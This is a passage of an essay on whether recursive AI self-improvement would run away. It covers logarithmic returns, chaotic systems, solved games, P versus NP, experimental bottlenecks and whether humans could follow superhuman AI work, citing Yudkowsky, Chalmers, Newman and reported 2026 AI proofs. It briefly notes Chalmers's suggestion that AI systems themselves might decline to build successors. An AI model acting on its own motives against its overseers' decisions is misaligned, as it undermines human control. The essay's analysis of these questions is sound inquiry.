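### What greater intelligence could not do

Further intelligence might be possible but not very useful. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which the benefit grows only as the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI does 1,000 units of work on improving itself and gains 6.9 units, the natural logarithm of 1,000. If it reinvests that gain, the total gain rises only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

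Thorstad thinks the evidence points towards returns of roughly this kind. He cites a survey which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. He also notes that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and doubts that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

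As with Felten's argument from chess, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. Progress also did not come from computing power alone. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. By Yudkowsky's rough figures, a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue while using only about a fifth of the computing power.

Weather forecasting has a firmer limit, which would also apply to a much more intelligent forecaster. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only ten doublings, or 20 days, to the forecast. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster.

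People can often manage a chaotic system by controlling it instead of predicting it. A pilot cannot forecast every gust of wind, but can correct the plane's course after each one. An AI that reacted faster could do the same in more situations.

Some games have a perfect strategy that no amount of intelligence can beat. Two careful children can always draw at noughts and crosses, and in 2007 computer scientists proved that perfect play in draughts also leads to a draw. Chess probably has a similar limit, but the best programs are already rated hundreds of points above the best humans. The room for machines to surpass people therefore varies greatly, even among board games.

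Other problems are hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially. If a program has to try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, making the computer a million times faster lets it handle only 20 more choices. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) used this kind of difficulty against Chalmers in *Theorem (informal statement)*. Chalmers had argued that the first human-level AI would probably come from an "extendible method", one that people could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. McDermott argued that no such method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can quickly find an answer whenever it can quickly check one. Almost no specialist believes that P = NP.

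Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that McDermott had set too high a standard by requiring each improved program to quickly solve every problem up to a certain size in a very hard class. An intelligence explosion requires only that programs become much better than humans, who cannot solve all those problems quickly either.

The reply is convincing, because the cases of a problem that matter are often not the hardest ones. Nobody could list every route through even 100 cities, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. Computational hardness rules out a machine that can solve everything, but it still allows machines to be much more capable than people.

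The need for experiments limits intelligence more in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky suggests that astronomers who thought twice as fast might just be twice as frustrated about waiting for a telescope, while pure mathematicians hardly have to wait for anything. He thinks most sciences are more like mathematics, since most laboratories shut at night while their researchers sleep, and someone would keep the equipment running if it were the main bottleneck. But if the researchers never slept, equipment might soon become the bottleneck.

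These limits constrain some abilities much more than others. AI might be far better than people at mathematics and engineering, but only slightly better at predicting next month's weather.

### Whether self-improvement would get that far

Even if the limit on useful ability is far above human level, self-improvement might stall before reaching it. Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the level needed for progress to keep accelerating. Thorstad adds that Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. Chalmers notes that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet helped to invent the computer. This is one example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that returns would hold up through dozens of generations.

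Yudkowsky expects an AI to begin with whatever improves it fastest. An improvement of 0.1 per cent an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold over a year, so it beats an investment that takes a year to return 100-fold. An AI would therefore rewrite its own code before it built chip factories. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to the code would eventually reach a ceiling, but he argues that by then the AI might be intelligent enough to find a much faster way of making new hardware.

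His example was predicting the shapes of proteins. He wrote that if an AI could do that by thinking alone, machines built from individual molecules would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins accurately by 2020, but six years later nobody has built anything like the molecular factories he described. This is only a partial test, because AlphaFold was a narrow tool rather than a general intelligence, but it does show that solving a famous intellectual problem can leave many practical problems unsolved.

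Self-improvement might also increase the wrong abilities. Chalmers points out that improving the ability that drives the loop, such as programming, need not improve others, such as scientific judgement or the ability to make peace. He thinks enough abilities would rise together to make the result important, partly because a system that is good at design could build other systems with the abilities it lacks. Building them is harder when nobody can reliably measure the missing ability. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people, or the AI systems themselves, might choose not to build the next generation.

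Newman has a more general reason for expecting an early stop. He writes that no recursive process in the Earth's history has ever spiralled completely out of control, as the planet's survival shows. Teachers train other teachers without causing a runaway in the quality of teaching, and better chips help engineers design chips without causing an explosion in computing. In his example, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets spends $5 million on research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and cannot finance an accelerating loop.

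Newman concludes that AI might level off at "modestly superhuman" ability, though he does not rule out rapid acceleration. His historical argument is good evidence that there is a limit but poor evidence of where it lies, because some of the runaways compared earlier grew about tenfold before they stopped, while others grew by a factor of 10²⁴. The history is also biased, because nobody would have survived to describe a process that destroyed the planet.

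Some processes transformed the world before they reached their limits. Roughly 10³⁰ microbes live on Earth today, which is about 100 doublings from a single cell. Their growth met limits long ago, but only after some of them had filled the air with oxygen. Human evolution also met limits, such as how large a baby's head can be at birth, and still produced a species whose mathematics no chimpanzee can understand.

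Newman's evidence about AI is more useful than the historical record. He expected chips for experiments, human-written training data and easy discoveries all to run short as AI approached the level of the best researchers. He also listed signs to watch for, including whether AI keeps improving without ever-larger budgets and whether it still depends on human data. Because these signs concern particular constraints, they could help show where improvement would level off.

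AI might also far surpass human ability without an explosion. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith says he is agnostic about whether self-improvement will run away, and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He writes that AI already outperforms people in many respects, and that "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" either way.

Davidson and Houlden's figures allow a rough check on this. The middle of their range for how much software could improve is worth about 11 years of progress at the recent pace. Without any acceleration, AI would make that much progress by about the end of 2037. That pace would be hard to sustain without self-improvement, though, because it has depended on rapidly growing spending on chips. The word "godlike" also describes how AI might seem to people, not whether they could understand it.

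### Faster, broader or impossible to understand

People might fail to understand an AI because it works too fast for them to follow, draws on more knowledge than any one person can hold, or uses ideas that no human could grasp even with unlimited time and a teacher. Only the third reason would put AI beyond human understanding in the strongest sense.

Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow a mind to think a million times as fast as a human, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. People could not supervise such a mind as it worked. But if it only thought human thoughts faster, they could still understand any one of its conclusions by taking the time to study it.

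Some things are already too big for one person to understand in full. No engineer knows what every transistor in a modern processor does, and the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to about 15,000 pages by many authors. People deal with this by dividing up the work. A group can also sometimes keep up with someone who is much more skilled than any of its members. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from a few strong young players. He won after four months, but said that he had never put so much effort into a game. A large team of experts might be able to follow an AI that none of them could follow alone.

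It is harder to say whether some ideas are permanently beyond humans. The novelist Greg Egan imagined a "General Intelligence Theorem" that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. This resembles the result in computing that a simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program a more complex one can. Yudkowsky replies that running a program is different from understanding it. With endless paper and patience, a person who could not learn linear algebra might simulate the brain of a great mathematician by hand, but would still not understand linear algebra.

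However, people can apparently understand every future technology anyone has imagined. Yudkowsky does not consider this strong evidence, since people could hardly have imagined a technology they were unable to think about.

Proofs that AI produced in 2026 are a small test of whether people can understand what AI discovers. People had missed these proofs but could follow them afterwards. In November a startup's AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. According to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, one of Anthropic's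 models found the argument, which is only five pages long.

So far, the amount of mathematics AI produces is a bigger problem for people than its difficulty. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models on a single day, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A mathematician who spent a week on each would need almost 14 years to read them all. Computers can check some proofs, but this only shows that the proofs are correct. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding them. People could stop trying to understand mathematics, and so lose track of it, long before it became too difficult for them.

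Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test, because a proof has to consist of small steps that a reader can check. A military strategy or the design of a new AI system might work even if no one could explain it that way. Today's models may not be far enough beyond people for their ideas to be impossible to understand, so the proofs are weak evidence about AI after dozens more doublings.

A proof can be too long for anyone to read without containing ideas that are hard to understand. In 2016 three computer scientists used a program to settle a question about whole numbers, and the proof took up 200 terabytes. Nobody could read it all, but the method, which was to check an enormous number of cases, was easy to understand. An AI's work would be conceptually inaccessible only if something besides its length kept people from understanding it. One sign of this would be a method that worked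 reliably in new situations but that able people still could not explain or reconstruct after years of study, even with the best teaching AI systems could give.
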